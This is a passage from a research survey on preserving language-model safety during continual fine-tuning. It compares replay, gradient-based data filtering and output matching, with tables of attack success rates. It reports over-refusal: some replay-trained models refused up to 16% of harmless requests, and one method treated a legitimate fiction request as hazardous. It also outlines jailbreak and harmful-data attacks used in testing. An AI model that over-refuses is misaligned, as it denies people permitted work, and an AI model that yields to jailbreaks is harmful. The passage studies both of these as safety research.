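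With 1% extra examples from the BeaverTails dataset, DataRx lowered Llama-3-8B's average attack success over seven tasks to 13.70%, compared with 59.23% when the examples were chosen at random. Some of this gain probably comes from avoiding bad examples. In *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026), mixing in BeaverTails made three of four models less safe than using no safety examples, so random draws from it are a weak baseline.

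These results suggest that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado may have excluded some of the most useful examples for training on stored answers, because they kept only harmful requests that the original model refused. The filter makes more sense for output matching. If the original model would answer a harmful request, matching its outputs would preserve that tendency.

### Filtering the new task's data

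A learner can also choose among the new task's examples and store no safety examples at all. This is the approach of Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. Their rule filters the incoming training data and does not choose the contents of a replay buffer. For each batch, it works as follows:

1. Compute the loss on every example and drop those more than one standard deviation from the mean.
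2. Compute the size of the loss gradient for each remaining example.
3. Train on the examples with gradients closest to the median, up to 20% of the batch.

The idea is that examples with large gradients push the model hardest away from its safety training. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned three models on general instructions, maths, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order. These are attack success rates on harmful requests from AdvBench, averaged over the four stages:

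| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the data | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Moderate gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Smallest gradients | 8.4% | 13.3% | 3.0% |

Even random selection made the models safer than training on all the data, possibly because less training does less damage. Choosing examples with moderate gradients improved safety much more, with little or no loss in average task performance. Choosing those with the smallest gradients made the models safer still but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Limiting the size of each update, a common way to handle large gradients, lowered attack success on Qwen2.5 only to 31.2%, so the harm comes from the content of the examples as well as the size of the updates they cause.

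Many of the high-gradient examples were ordinary questions with very short answers. In a sample of 10,000 instructions, answers in the high-gradient group averaged 11.5 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 54.6 in the moderate group. The models tend to write long answers, so learning to give a one-word answer requires a large change.

Short answers can't be the whole explanation. In experiments by Alssum and colleagues, training a model to label film reviews as positive or negative raised attack success to only 6.2%, compared with 66.0% after training on maths problems, which require several steps of reasoning. However, the two papers used different models and training settings.

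The filter needs no safety data, but training with it takes 1.5 times as long as training on all the data. Bach and colleagues did not compare the filter with replay, combine the two, or measure over-refusal.

### Replay compared with other continual-learning methods

Alssum and colleagues compared replay with other ways to prevent forgetting. They imagined a company that fine-tunes its model on customers' data, which might include harmful examples. They first trained Llama 2 7B on 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless ones with answers. Then they fine-tuned it on one customer task at a time, using data that was either clean or 10% harmful answers.

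DER and A-GEM use a buffer of harmful requests with refusals, equal to 5% of the customer's data. A-GEM, a faster variant of GEM, uses its exemplars only to block updates. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to weights that mattered for safety, and Learning without Forgetting (LwF) preserves the model's internal outputs on the customer's data. SafeInstr, an existing safety method, trains on stored answers. The table gives attack success:

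| | Maths, clean | Sentiment, clean | Code, clean | Maths, 10% harmful | Sentiment, 10% harmful | Code, 10% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% | 76.7% | 78.3% | 86.9% |
| DER | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 2.3% | 5.9% | 1.7% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 16.6% | 15.0% | 6.8% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% | – | – | – |
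| SafeInstr | – | – | – | 5.8% | 6.4% | 7.2% |

On clean data, both replay methods did better than EWC and LwF on every task, except that A-GEM tied with EWC on sentiment. On harmful data, A-GEM weakened considerably while DER did not. DER scored 0.2 to 2.8 points below ordinary fine-tuning on the customer tasks.

The attack success rates reported for LwF are identical on clean and harmful data for all three tasks, so one set may be a copying error. In a separate test on maths, LwF's attack success rate rose from 2.7% with 10% harmful data to 55.6% with 20%. DER's rose only from 2.3% to 3.5%, and reached 4.8% with 30%. DER replays refusals regardless of what the customer uploads, while LwF uses only the customer's data.

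In Alssum and colleagues' tests, matching the original model's outputs (DER) led to fewer harmful answers than training on stored answers (SafeInstr). Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found the reverse on Mistral. The original models probably explain much of the difference. The Mistral model answered half of all harmful requests, so its outputs were a poor target to match, whereas Alssum and colleagues' model had just been trained on 5,000 refusals.

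After fine-tuning on data with 10% harmful examples, however, the DER models refused 8.9% to 16.1% of harmless requests, compared with about 1% for ordinary fine-tuning and 1.4% to 3.0% for LwF. The comparison omits the refusal rate before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of this over-refusal DER added and how much it preserved from the original model.

Buffer size mattered little here. With DER, attack success on the maths task with 10% harmful data was 3.5% with 50 stored examples, 2.4% with 150 and 2.3% with 250. But in Pham and colleagues' experiments, 50 random examples left attack success at about 51%. A small buffer may be enough to maintain refusals that a model has already learned well, but too small to teach a model to refuse in the first place.

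### Model capacity and self-generated replay

Replay can preserve old behaviour only if the model has room for both old and new knowledge. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested this limit in *Forgetting in Language Models* with a network of six million weights. After training on about 20 tokens per weight, mostly in English, the network could learn Spanish without getting worse at English if a penalty kept its English outputs stable. After 17,000 tokens per weight, the network was nearly full, and any improvement in Spanish made its English worse. A stronger penalty protected English but prevented the network from learning Spanish properly.

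Larger models forgot less, with or without replay, but replay reduced forgetting more than increasing model size did. Replay also let the model learn quickly at a high learning rate while forgetting little. Without it, a high learning rate caused much more forgetting than a low one.

A language model can also write its own replay examples. Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B only the marker that begins a text, and it produced passages resembling its original training data, such as the start of a scientific paper or a computer program. They then fine-tuned the model on Verilog, a chip-design language, while replaying these passages and penalising changes in its outputs. The penalty almost eliminated forgetting on tests of science and general knowledge.

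Output matching worked equally well on text from another model's training data. But when the researchers trained the model to predict the words in that text, it was learning unfamiliar text on top of the new task, and it forgot more than it did with no replay.

With self-generated text, the two objectives are equivalent on average. Let π be the original model and θ the one in training. The difference between their distributions over texts x is

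$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi \,\|\, p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\pi}\big[\log p_\pi(x) - \log p_\theta(x)\big]$$

The first term does not depend on θ, so minimising the difference is the same as training the new model to predict text generated by the original model. In practice, output matching gives less noisy gradients because it uses the original model's probabilities for every next word instead of only the word that was sampled.

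Replaying a model's own text, like output matching, will therefore tend to preserve the model's faults. General text may also contain few refusals, and Marek and colleagues did not measure whether their method preserved refusals. GR-SAP, the method by Fang and colleagues, addresses both problems. It prompts the model to write safety-related requests and answer them, uses a second model to find unsafe answers, and revises those answers before replay. Requests that the model first answered unsafely make up half of the replayed examples if there are enough.

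Fang and colleagues mixed in different safety examples as 10% of the fine-tuning data. Averaged over five tasks, the models gave these shares of harmful answers:

| | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety examples | 0.95% | 6.28% | 16.41% | 45.54% |
| BeaverTails | 14.01% | 31.60% | 42.21% | 43.42% |
| Aegis, another public dataset | 2.53% | 3.62% | 11.78% | 12.81% |
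| Self-generated (GR-SAP) | 0.50% | 0.58% | 10.70% | 13.68% |

OLMo 2's original safety data is public, and replaying it gave 0.60%, about the same as replaying self-generated examples. A developer without the original data may therefore lose little by generating replacements. Revising the unsafe answers also worked better than discarding them, which fits the finding with DataRx that hard requests are more useful.

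However, the revisions could increase over-refusal. For example, the paper presents Llama's agreement to describe a murder scene for a crime novel as potentially hazardous, though many people would consider the request legitimate. The main evaluation measures harmful answers and task accuracy but not over-refusal.

### Direct requests and deliberate attacks

The safety tests differ in how hard they try to make a model misbehave:

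| | Harmful requests in the test | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ruellan and Benavides-Prado | Fixed direct requests | None |
| Pham and colleagues | SALAD-Bench | Requests modified to get past refusals |
| Bach and colleagues | AdvBench and HarmBench | Optimised jailbreaks, on Llama-3.1 only |
| Alssum and colleagues | AdvBench, DirectHarm and HEx-PHI | Harmful examples in the training data |
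| Marek and colleagues | None | None |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. Bach and colleagues used a version of HarmBench that mixes direct requests with jailbreaks, some of them found by automated optimisation. The attack success rate on Llama-3.1 was 5.0% with their filter, 17.2% with random selection and 27.8% with all the data. They give no separate result for the optimised jailbreaks, so it is unclear how well the filter protects against the strongest attacks.

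None of the replay experiments includes the closest equivalent of PGD, in which an attacker uses the fine-tuned model's gradients to find text that makes it comply. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado list such attacks, along with multi-turn conversations and instructions hidden in other text, as tests still to be done. An attack success rate of 1.0% therefore shows that the model refuses direct requests, but an attacker could keep rewording a request until the model answers. The experiments also used models with at most nine billion weights, so the trade-off between harmful answers and over-refusal could differ in larger models.
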